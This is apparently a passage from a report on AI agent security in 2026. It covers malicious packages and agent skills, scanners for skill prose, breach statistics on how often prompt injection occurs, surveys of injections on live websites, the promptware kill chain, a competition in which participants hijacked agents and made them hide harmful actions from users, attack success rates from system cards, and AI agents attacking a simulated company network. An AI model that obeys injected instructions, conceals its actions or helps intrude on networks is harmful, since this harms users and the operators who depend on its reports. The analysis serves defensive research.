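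Attackers have since published malware with valid provenance. In September 2026, someone with stolen access to the dforge-mcp project changed its release job, which then published a malicious version. CloudSEK, which investigated, said "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*). Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten more malicious releases with valid provenance.

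Trusted publishing, which both Nx and Cline adopted, also had a flaw. npm identified an approved project by its name, so if the owner renamed or deleted the project, a stranger could register the old name and publish the package. Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages exposed this way. GitHub announced a fix in October 2026.

Skills have the same problems, and they can also rely on outside instructions that change after review, which is harder to avoid. In June 2026 the security company AIR published a harmless skill that told agents to get further instructions from a web page, then changed the page after the skill had passed review (Hoppe, 2026, *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*). The skill file stayed the same, so a signature on it would have remained valid. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents, a figure that Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security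 scanner*, attributes only to the company.

A package can download further code too, but a reviewer can treat that as suspicious, whereas agents normally look up documentation on the web. A marketplace could require skills to contain all their instructions, but that would ban skills that rely on current documentation. MCP servers are harder still to review, because 67% of those in Ox Security's data ran on the publisher's own machines, where a user can't check which code is running.

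### Scanning instructions

Scanners can check the scripts inside a skill just as they check a package, but they miss some attacks in both. The code in indexed-btree got past many scanners. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes an infected skill that had passed three automated checks and was part of a campaign that spread a Windows password stealer. *ASTELD* therefore oversimplifies when it contrasts packages, where scanners can detect malicious code, with skills, where they can't detect malicious prose.

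Language models can help check the prose in skills. When Schmotz and colleagues asked models to judge whether skills were safe, the models approved between 88% and 99% of the clean ones and caught most of the injected ones. *MalSkills* (2026) combines a language model with formal rules to scan for malicious skills. It flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and human reviewers confirmed that 400 were malicious. Of those, 262 were previously unreported and came from marketplaces that already scanned their skills, so the tool finds attacks that other scanners miss. But people still had to rule out the 220 false alarms, and nobody knows how many malicious skills the tool missed.

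Attackers can also adapt their wording to evade the scanner, as Nasr and colleagues did to defeat the filters. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), based on 35,878 skills, reports that some already contain instructions hidden from reviewers.

A model cannot judge the backup instruction in the presentation skill from the text alone, because it also needs to know which servers the company uses. Most of the judging models in *SKILL-INJECT* kept rejecting skills even after a policy had approved the action. The company can enforce such a policy outside the model by letting the agent connect only to approved servers, which would block the upload however the skill worded it. This would not stop a skill from deleting files or slanting a report, because neither requires a connection to the attacker.

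## How often prompt injection appears in real attacks

Most of the prompt injections described so far were researchers' demonstrations. The main exceptions are the Cline compromise, which probably began with an injection, and some malicious skills. These cases show that attackers can use prompt injection, but not how often they choose it over a stolen password or an unpatched server.

### The usual ways in

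The US telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), based on its own data and that of many contributors. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier (Verizon, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). They used stolen or misused credentials in 13% (Underhill, *2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Verizon now counts pretexting, in which an attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story, separately from credential abuse, and its share is 6% (TechTarget, *Verizon 2026 DBIR*).

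These percentages are based on 19,905 breaches, according to a chart that TechNadu reproduces. A method that attackers used in one of every thousand breaches would therefore appear in about 20 of them.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes a similar breakdown based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives these shares for the cases in which investigators could identify how the attacker first got in:

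| Way in | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 32% | A software flaw with a CVE number |
| Voice phishing | 11% | A live caller who talks the victim into giving access |
| Prior compromise | 10% | Access that a different group had already gained |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | Login details from malware, leaks or criminal forums |
| Web compromise | 8% | Hacked websites, malicious adverts, manipulated search results |
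| Email phishing | 6% | Deceptive emails |
| Insider threat | 6% | Mostly North Korean IT workers |
| Third-party compromise | 5% | Access through another organisation's accounts or systems |
| Other | 13% | Includes software supply-chain compromise, password guessing and SQL injection |

Verizon's figure for third parties is much higher, at 48% of breaches, but it counts every breach that involved a third party, however the attackers got in, so it overlaps with the other shares. Mandiant counts only cases where attackers got in through another organisation's systems, and puts compromised software packages under "other".

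Mandiant doesn't list prompt injection among the ways attackers get in, even in its examples of "other". Its section on AI is mostly about attackers who use AI. One example is an npm package whose malware searched for AI command-line tools and prompted them to look for configuration files, much as the Nx malware did. The malware was already running on the victim's computer by then, so the attacker didn't get in through the prompt.

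Verizon's announcement also gives no figure for prompt injection. The AI risks it discusses are employees' use of unapproved AI tools, growth in automated web traffic and attackers' use of AI to exploit known flaws faster. Anthropic contributed data to the DBIR, but those data concerned attackers who used AI, not attacks on AI systems (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*).

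The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited. The list helps organisations decide what to patch first, but it can't show how common prompt injection is. An entry doesn't indicate whether attackers used the flaw against one victim or thousands. The list also includes only flaws with a CVE number, which a flaw in a vendor's product can get but a company's badly configured in-house agent usually can't.

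A technique can be a permanent part of the attack surface and still account for few breaches. SQL injection, for example, has been publicly known since the 1990s, and Mandiant still found enough of it in 2025 to mention it, but too little to report its share separately.

### Injections on public websites

Researchers have also searched the web for prompt injections. An injection on a web page can cause harm only if an agent reads it, follows it, and has tools that can do what the attacker wants. A count of injections on web pages therefore does not measure how many models were deceived or how much harm resulted.

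Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* summarises an April 2026 report by the security company Forcepoint on ten injections it had found on live websites. Some were mild, such as a claim that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page, and an instruction to credit a named consultant and recommend his services. Others would have been serious if they had worked, including a command for coding agents to delete files, a request for a secret key, and complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal.

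Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani called the PayPal injection "weaponized" because it specified the amount, the address and every step. Those details are good evidence of what its author wanted, but the injection could have cost someone money only if an agent with access to a payment account had read the page and followed the instructions. Forcepoint reported no model obeying any of the ten injections, including this one, and no harm from them.

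Google searched much more widely that month, using Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google's researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Gemini judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the first matches were articles about prompt injection.

Many of the real injections were pranks, such as a hidden request that the AI change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, some wanted to promote their business, and some wanted to keep AI agents away. One tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. The researchers found a few attempts to steal data and several to delete a user's files, but most of these looked like experiments or pranks. They didn't find significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers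 had published in 2025.

Google reports that the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but doesn't give its size, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The increase suggests growing interest, though it is based on only a few months of data.

The most detailed survey is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026). The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases. They added results from two services that scan the internet for connected machines. After checking 31,206 matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl data, they found injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, across 285 of nearly 25 million sites.

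Site owners and users had mostly copied a few standard texts, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. These are some of the commonest:

| What the text tells the model to do | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Return random numbers | 3,504 | 373 |
| Tell a story on a given topic | 1,463 | 2 |
| Send the user to another website | 1,262 | 1 |
| Stop with an error | 1,181 | 5 |
| Repeat a fixed text indefinitely | 1,023 | 1,018 |
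| Treat this page as the authority on its subject | 541 | 1 |

Only the instructions to send users elsewhere and to trust a single source clearly work against the user, and each appears on one site. Several of the others could be a site's defence against AI systems that copy its content. For example, a program that returns random numbers instead of a summary is identifiable as an AI, and its operator gets nothing useful. Khodayari and colleagues attributed about 4,000 injections to protecting data, 3,000 to identifying bots, and about 1,500 to attempts to manipulate someone's reputation.

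The researchers also tested whether models would obey the injections, in 5,200 trials with 13 models. Compliance depended on the page's format. When software reduced the page to plain text, smaller models followed the injection in up to 8% of trials. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments. The page's structure marks a comment as separate from the article, whereas in plain text the injected instruction looks like part of it.

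Even a 1% success rate could matter on a busy page, because a thousand visits by agents would produce about ten successes. But nobody knows how many agents read these pages or what tools they had. Success in these trials also means only that the model followed the instructions in the text, which in the most common template were to produce some numbers.

Injections appeared on eight pages in a million, and most were harmless, so Help Net Security overstated the threat when it headlined its account of the Google and Forcepoint findings *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* and described the web as slowly filling up with traps. But surveys of this kind miss the best attacks. Google and Khodayari's team both searched for known phrases, and the EchoLeak email contained none of the usual ones because its instructions addressed the human recipient. Khodayari and colleagues report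 that 99% of the injections they found openly tried to override the model's task, but that may partly reflect the search, since many of their search phrases were versions of that command. Web archives also leave out private email and most social media.

Underhill (August 2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. This is a stronger sign of intent than an isolated injection on a web page, because criminals don't usually build tools for a method they expect to be useless, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used the tools successfully.

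### The promptware paper

The Forcepoint and Google studies found injections without showing that they worked. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, collected cases in which models did obey. They argue that prompt injection has developed into a way of delivering malware, which they call promptware. Security analysts often describe an intrusion as a kill chain, meaning the sequence of steps an attacker goes through. Brodt and colleagues propose seven steps for promptware:

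1. **Initial access:** the attacker's text enters the model's context.
2. **Privilege escalation:** the text gets the model past its safety training or its operator's instructions.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the model looks for files, tools and other agents it can reach.
4. **Persistence:** the instructions survive into later sessions, for example in the agent's memory.
5. **Command and control:** the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
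6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other agents, users or programs.
7. **Actions on objective:** the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as sending out data.

An attack can skip steps. Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, used five steps. It arrived as an email, used role-play to bypass an AI email assistant's restrictions, and stayed in the mailbox, where the assistant could retrieve it again. The assistant then leaked data and copied the instructions into outgoing messages, which could infect the recipients' assistants.

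Brodt and colleagues examined 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. They state that at least 21 involved four or more steps, but their table of totals shows 22. Of these, 13 had four steps, nine had five, and none had six or seven. The number of cases with four or more steps rose from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and early 2026.

Part of this total depends on a broad definition of persistence. EchoLeak counts as a four-step attack because the malicious email stayed in the victim's mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, but every email stays in a mailbox until someone deletes it. Even so, the later attacks are more ambitious than the early ones. For example, ZombieAgent stored instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, where they could affect every later conversation.

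The paper doesn't separate demonstrations from crimes, but readers can count them from its references. Researchers or security companies demonstrated 34 of the 36 attacks. Another was a test by the *Guardian*, which showed that hidden text on a web page could change ChatGPT's search results. The paper's reference to that test also mentions a cryptocurrency theft but gives no details.

The remaining case involved a real loss. In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over about $47,000. But Freysa was a public game in which people paid to try this, and the winning message was the 482nd attempt. The attack had only three steps, so all the cases with four or more steps were demonstrations. They show what attackers could do to products that people were using, but not that criminals had done it.

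Outside the 36 cases, Brodt and colleagues give the theft of about $100,000 from AIXBT, an AI cryptocurrency bot, in March 2025 as an example of promptware's financial impact. The headline of one news report they cite attributes the loss to a hacker who gained unauthorised access to the bot's dashboard. If that is right, the theft was an ordinary break-in rather than a prompt injection.

The paper also suggests that prompt injection often adds less to an attack than the comparison to malware implies. Only two of the 36 attacks used prompts for command and control. In demonstrations against Devin, a coding agent, and Claude's computer-use feature, the injection got the agent to run a program, and conventional malware carried out the rest of the attack. Antivirus software could detect that malware regardless of how it arrived.

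### Is prompt injection rare or just uncounted?

There are at least four possible reasons why prompt injection barely appears in the breach figures. Two imply that attackers rarely used it, and the other two imply that investigators missed it or recorded it as something else.

Until recently, few agents could do much for an attacker. Google's researchers say that AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably even after an injection had worked. Cline added its issue agent on 21 December 2025, after the period covered by the DBIR had ended and ten days before Mandiant's ended. Seven of the 21 most recent cases in the promptware paper involve coding assistants, which can often run code and reach passwords. If real attacks were rare mainly because there were few useful targets, they should increase as companies give agents more access.

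Attackers also had easier options. A caller who persuades a help desk to reset a password gets a working account without having to find an agent or work around its restrictions. Criminals can get access from each other too. In 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, one group broke in and another took over, and the median time between the two was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Criminals who can get access this way have little reason to try an injection that may work once in a hundred attempts. But this explanation is weaker for targets that are easier to inject. An injection against Cline required only a GitHub account and a line of text, and Claude followed the injected instructions in all of Khan's tests.

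Poor records are the third possible reason. An agent's logs may show that it opened a web address without showing which sentence in which document led it there. The attacker can also hide the evidence, as the EchoLeak researchers and the account that probably attacked Cline did. Bargury recovered that account's original issue title only because a public archive had kept a copy, and a company's internal systems may have no such archive. Mandiant's percentages leave out investigations that never established how the attacker got in, so an untraceable injection wouldn't appear in them.

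Even when the records are good, an incident's category may not show that an injection was involved. Mandiant usually counts a case as stolen credentials when the first sign of trouble is an attacker signing in with a valid password. It would do the same if an injection had made an agent reveal that password a month earlier and nobody had noticed. EchoLeak has a CVE number, so a criminal's use of it would have been counted as an exploit. A company that installed Cline's unauthorised release would probably be counted under software supply-chain compromise, even if investigators agreed that the attack had started with an injection.

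The surveys of websites help to separate these explanations because they don't depend on victims' logs or Mandiant's categories. If criminals had been using prompt injection on a large scale in late 2025, some of it should have appeared on public web pages, but the surveys found mostly pranks and attempts to keep bots away. Mandiant also judged that AI did not yet directly cause breaches in 2025, but that statement is mainly about attackers who use AI, so it is weaker evidence about attacks on AI systems. Together, the surveys and Mandiant's statement suggest that prompt injection really was a rare cause of breaches in 2025, at least through the open web. Attacks by email or inside build pipelines are harder to rule out, since nobody can search private mailboxes the way Google searched Common Crawl.

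Those figures are a poor guide to 2026, when more agents had useful privileges and criminals were reportedly building tools to attack them. The next editions may not show an increase clearly either. Unless investigators start to record whether an agent read a stranger's text before it acted, a rise in prompt injection could be counted as a rise in exploits, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromises.

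## What happens when an attacker can try an AI agent many times

Breach figures don't measure how well an agent would resist repeated attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

### A competition to hijack agents

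Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the competition with UK and US government AI institutes and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. The agent called tools in 18 of them, for example to shop or control home devices. It worked on code in 15, and in the other eight it operated a computer by looking at screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard.

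Each scenario began partway through a conversation. In one, a user asked an agent to check for urgent emails, and the inbox contained a marketing message that the attacker controlled. The participant had to write text in that message to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Participants could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action the agent had to take. They also saw how the agent responded to each attempt, and could revise their text as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if software confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's reply hid this from the user.

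Some attacks succeeded against each model. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% (about one in 200) for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% (about one in 12) for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers left four early scenarios out of the results. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 remaining scenarios, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Newer models have since replaced both.

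The number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. The rise would have slowed if participants had soon run out of good ideas. Against several models it sped up between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a working technique and were reusing it. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a reworded version of a successful text counted as another success in the same scenario. Successes could therefore rise steadily even if participants weren't steadily succeeding in new scenarios.

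### Are these rates an upper bound?

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to attacks that get a single turn. Criminals would usually know much less than the participants did. Someone who emails a company's assistant can't normally see what its user has asked, and may not know which tools it has or how the company's system labels the email. The organisers also had vendors switch off the filters that usually scan a model's input and output. Most of the models ran without writing out their reasoning first, which may have made them easier to fool.

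The rates could be too low in other respects, because they exclude many attempts that did harm but didn't hide the attack. A user who reads about a payment in the agent's reply may be able to complain to the bank, but the agent has already made the payment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply also met the other criteria in only about half of those cases. Opus 4.5's reply met them in 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it did so in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate.

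The competition also excluded attacks that develop over several turns. Its averages combine beginners with a few skilled participants who disproportionately influenced the results, so an expert might do much better than the average. The rates are an upper bound only for an attacker of about the participants' average skill who gets one turn and needs to stay hidden.

### Testing the formula for repeated attempts

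For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success has the same form as in the earlier example of twenty attempts at 5%:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Results for Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025 provide a check on the formula. In a different Gray Swan test, which used stronger attacks than the average attempt in the competition, 4.7% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Attackers succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The formula predicts about 38% and 99%, which is close for ten attempts but far too high for 100.

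The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose that 37% of scenarios can never be broken, and that each attempt on the other 63% succeeds 7.5% of the time. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 4.7%. Attackers would break 34% of all scenarios within ten attempts at each, and nearly all of the vulnerable 63% within 100, after which further attempts would achieve almost nothing. Other mixtures would also fit the three figures, and the resistant scenarios may have a very small chance of being broken rather than none. But whenever scenarios differ, the formula overestimates the result if p is an average, because extra attempts on a scenario that has already been broken don't add to the count.

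Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the testing report that the company published with the model in July, contains a clearer example. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the agent operated a computer screen. Without extra safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the successes had been equally likely in every scenario, the attacker would probably have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14.

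A company that runs one agent for one job therefore learns little from an average. If its agent resembles the weak group in the example above, an attacker has a 54% chance of success within ten attempts and is almost certain to succeed within 100, but if it resembles the resistant group, further attempts hardly help. The company may not know which group its agent resembles until someone has tested that agent with its own tools and instructions. Attackers who can choose their targets will look for weak agents.

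### Newer models and stronger attackers

Models have become much harder to inject since Opus 4.5. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic used a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks that people had written against other models and that had worked on several of them. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. The formula gives about 3% for Opus 5 and 38% for Sol within 15 attempts, which is again higher than the test found.

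Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports results on an enlarged version of the benchmark, with nine more scenarios and about 670 more attacks. The 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 rose to 4.8%, which reflects changes to the test rather than a weaker model. The main change was the added attacks, although the test also now included the classifiers that pass some requests to an older model. Fable 5.1 did better, at 1.0%. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

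The attacks in this benchmark are fixed, so even the 15-attempt figures don't show what happens when an attacker learns from each failure. Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks by trying them on models. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it would later use in the test, though against earlier models. These are the results for Opus 5, when it could write out its reasoning before acting:

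| Test | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken without injection safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, July | 200 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, September | 200 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Computer use, July | 200 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, July | 10 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, September | 10 | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

In the two browser tests, the attacks came from professional testers and not from Shade.

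The stronger attacker had trained for longer and on more varied attacks than the earlier one. Against Opus 5 without injection safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in the July coding test, and 90.93% succeeded with the stronger attacker in September. Anthropic calls the new test "highly permissive" and doesn't expect real attackers to do so well, since they can't train on their target in this way. That is a fair reason not to treat either figure as a forecast, and a reader who saw only the July figure couldn't have told how much it depended on the attacker.

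The September coding results partly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is easier to inject. A classifier passed it any request that looked as if it might involve hacking. In the new coding test, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 went through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier, a safeguard against people misusing the model, had therefore made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection. Some of the attacks on Opus 5 also went through Opus 4.8, but others succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

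Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. It also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Anthropic's small model, Haiku 5.5, resisted attacks less well than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Companies often choose small models for high-volume work, where an agent may read a lot of untrusted content.

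### Which kind of agent is weakest?

Attacks in the competition succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.82% of attempts), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did better because their scenarios came from real coding sessions, which resemble the material developers use in safety training. If so, the coding scenarios may give the most realistic rates, and attacks might also have succeeded less often in the other scenarios if those had been more realistic.

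The order has since changed. On the September benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts broke Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. Most of Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness was also in operating a screen. But attackers using the stronger version of Shade broke nearly every coding scenario for every model tested, while those using the older version broke only two of Fable 5.1's 14 screen scenarios.

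So there is no fixed ranking of safe and unsafe jobs. VentureBeat noted that the rates for Opus 4.8 differed by an order of magnitude between surfaces, the settings in which an agent works, such as a code project or a browser. In the July card's tests of Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded in coding and 31.5% in the browser. But those tests also used different attackers, so the gap doesn't show that browsing is four times as dangerous as coding.

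### What zero successes in 129 scenarios can rule out

In the July card, none of the attacks on Opus 5 worked in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called prompt injection the biggest security flaw in AI agents.

The zero is the result for the model and its safeguards combined. The agent ran in the auto mode of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks. In this mode, detectors check what the agent reads for injected instructions, and a separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. With both turned off, attackers broke Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The older Opus 4.8 failed in 81 scenarios without the safeguards and in one with them. The safeguards therefore account for much of the result, and an agent that uses Opus 5 through another company's software may not have them.

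Even for the protected product, 129 scenarios are a small sample. If attackers could break 2.3% of all such scenarios within ten attempts, there would be a 5% chance that they would break none in a random sample of 129. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore rules out rates above 2.3%. It doesn't rule out a rate of 1%, at which a test of this size would find no successes more than a quarter of the time. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would give a much lower limit, but ten attempts on one scenario provide little evidence about the others.

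The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what agents will meet, and no one knows how to draw such a sample. Anthropic says the testers in its September test developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then applied them to the newer ones. The zero in that test therefore shows that auto mode stops attacks that weren't designed to get past it. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve published defences they tested by designing attacks for each one, and a fair test of auto mode would let attackers design attacks for it too.

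Anthropic built and ran the browser tests itself. Gray Swan produced the other benchmark and Shade, but it works with the developers whose models it tests, and Anthropic proposed the competition. Anthropic has an interest in good results, particularly in comparisons with its rivals. However, it also published the test in which attackers broke Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios, which it could have left out. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's disclosures for Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's for GPT-5.2 and Google's for Gemini 3, and found that neither rival gave attack success rates by type of agent and number of attempts, so outsiders had less to check for those models.

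### One text and many readers

An attacker doesn't have to try the same agent again and again. The attacker can put one text on a public page and wait for different agents to read it, or send one email to a thousand inboxes. The expected number of hijacked agents is then:

pages read × share of pages that are poisoned × share of injections obeyed

In a hypothetical case, a company's agents read one million web pages a day for all its customers, and one page in 10,000 contains a malicious injection. The agents therefore encounter 100 injections a day. If they follow 0.5% of them, the company can expect an average of one hijack every two days.

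The second number is probably too high for the web as a whole. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages in a million, and most were harmless. At that rate, with everything else the same, the agents would be hijacked about once in 25 days, and most of those hijacks would do no damage. But attackers can choose pages that agents are likely to visit, such as product reviews or documentation for popular software. The 0.5% is also uncertain because it comes from participants who knew the conversation they were attacking, whereas the author of a public page has to write for conversations that haven't happened yet.

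Hijacks that average one every two days could still come in bursts. When Gray Swan reran attacks that had succeeded against the strongest models, at least half worked again on the same model. A text that works is therefore likely to hijack many of the agents that read it, while most other texts are likely to hijack none. The company might see nothing for months and then hundreds of hijacks in a day, after an effective injection appears on a busy page. It would have little time to respond, though it might notice sooner than if the hijacks came one at a time.

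For the agents in this example to be hijacked only once a year, they could obey no more than one injection in 36,500. A tester would need about 110,000 attempts that represent real attacks, with no successes, to show this with 95% confidence. No published browser test comes close to this standard. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that safeguards had reduced the success rate of attacks on its browser extension to 1.4%, it warned that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

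The harm from a given rate of successful injections depends on the agents' tools. One misleading summary every two days may be tolerable, but one unauthorised bank payment probably isn't. Limiting the tools helps even when nobody knows exactly how many injections succeed.

### What limits an attacker's retries

The tests give attackers hundreds of attempts and let them see the results. In both the July and September cards, Anthropic argues that real attackers usually can't tune their attacks to a target because they don't know how the company has set up its agent. It also argues that each extra attempt makes detection more likely.

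Detection can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stops the attack. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 5), or about 9%. Without detection, it would approach 100%. If the chance of detection is only 0.5% per attempt, the attacker succeeds half the time.

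One way to detect an attack is to watch for failed tool calls, as David C advises. An injection may cause the agent to call a tool it isn't allowed to use, or to give a tool the wrong details, and the software can record the error. But an injection that the model ignores leads to no tool call, so this log would miss it. Detectors that check incoming text can catch some of those attempts. In either case, someone has to look at the records and respond. The account that probably attacked Cline publicly opened several test issues over a few days, and nobody stopped it.

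Confirmation steps limit retries in a different way. Suppose the agent has to ask its user before it sends money, and the user would approve one malicious request in ten. If the user reports the first suspicious request and the company blocks the attacker, a thousand emails give the attacker no better odds than one in ten, because the first request that reaches the user either succeeds or gets the attacker blocked. If the user clicks "no" and carries on, the attacker can keep trying until the user tires of checking. Auto mode hands some of the checking to a classifier, which doesn't get tired, but an attacker with access to the same product can practise on it.

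The attacker also gets little feedback. Someone who sends an injection to a private assistant may hear nothing, and can't tell whether the model refused, the filter removed the email or the user never asked a relevant question. Competition participants saw every response. Even a little feedback can help. In *AutoDojo*, attackers improved their injections after learning only whether each one had worked. Some agents provide feedback by design, such as an agent that answers issues on a public software project and posts its replies where the attacker can read them.

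These limits apply to attempts on the real target, but an attacker can do much of the work elsewhere. Khan tested his attack on Cline using his own copy of the project, so Cline had no failed attempts to notice. Anyone can pay to use the same commercial models that the targets use. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks often carry over from one model to another. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One participant's template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with its own controls, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

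Practice is most useful on a model at least as resistant as the target. None of the successful attacks on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A company can make an accurate practice copy harder to build by keeping its agent's instructions, tools and filters private. Open-source projects can't hide as much, so a low success rate per attempt protects them less than it seems to. An attacker can practice on a copy and may then need only one attempt that the project can see.

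## An AI agent attacking a simulated company network

An agent can also be the attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has given agents access to part of a simulated company network, told them to break into the rest, and measured how far they got. The agents use flawed programs and stolen login details, as human intruders do, and no prompt injection. The tests therefore show what a persistent attacker can do with an attack surface that already existed.

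### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a network for practising attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, in which an attack on a company takes 32 steps and, AISI estimates, would take a person about 20 hours. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

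The agent starts with access to the network and has to find out what else is on it, break into one machine after another, and finally steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the agent as a standard loop with ordinary security-testing tools. When the record of a long run grows too large for the model to read, the software condenses it so the agent can continue.

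Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected partners. It averaged 22 steps over ten runs, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. TechInformed reports that AISI and its US counterpart later tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

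| Model | Runs that finished The Last Ones |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |

With only ten runs, a model that finishes three could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the step from three to six could be partly luck. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower in three of ten runs, and the earlier version had got stuck on that range, which suggests a real improvement. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed The Last Ones by the summer.

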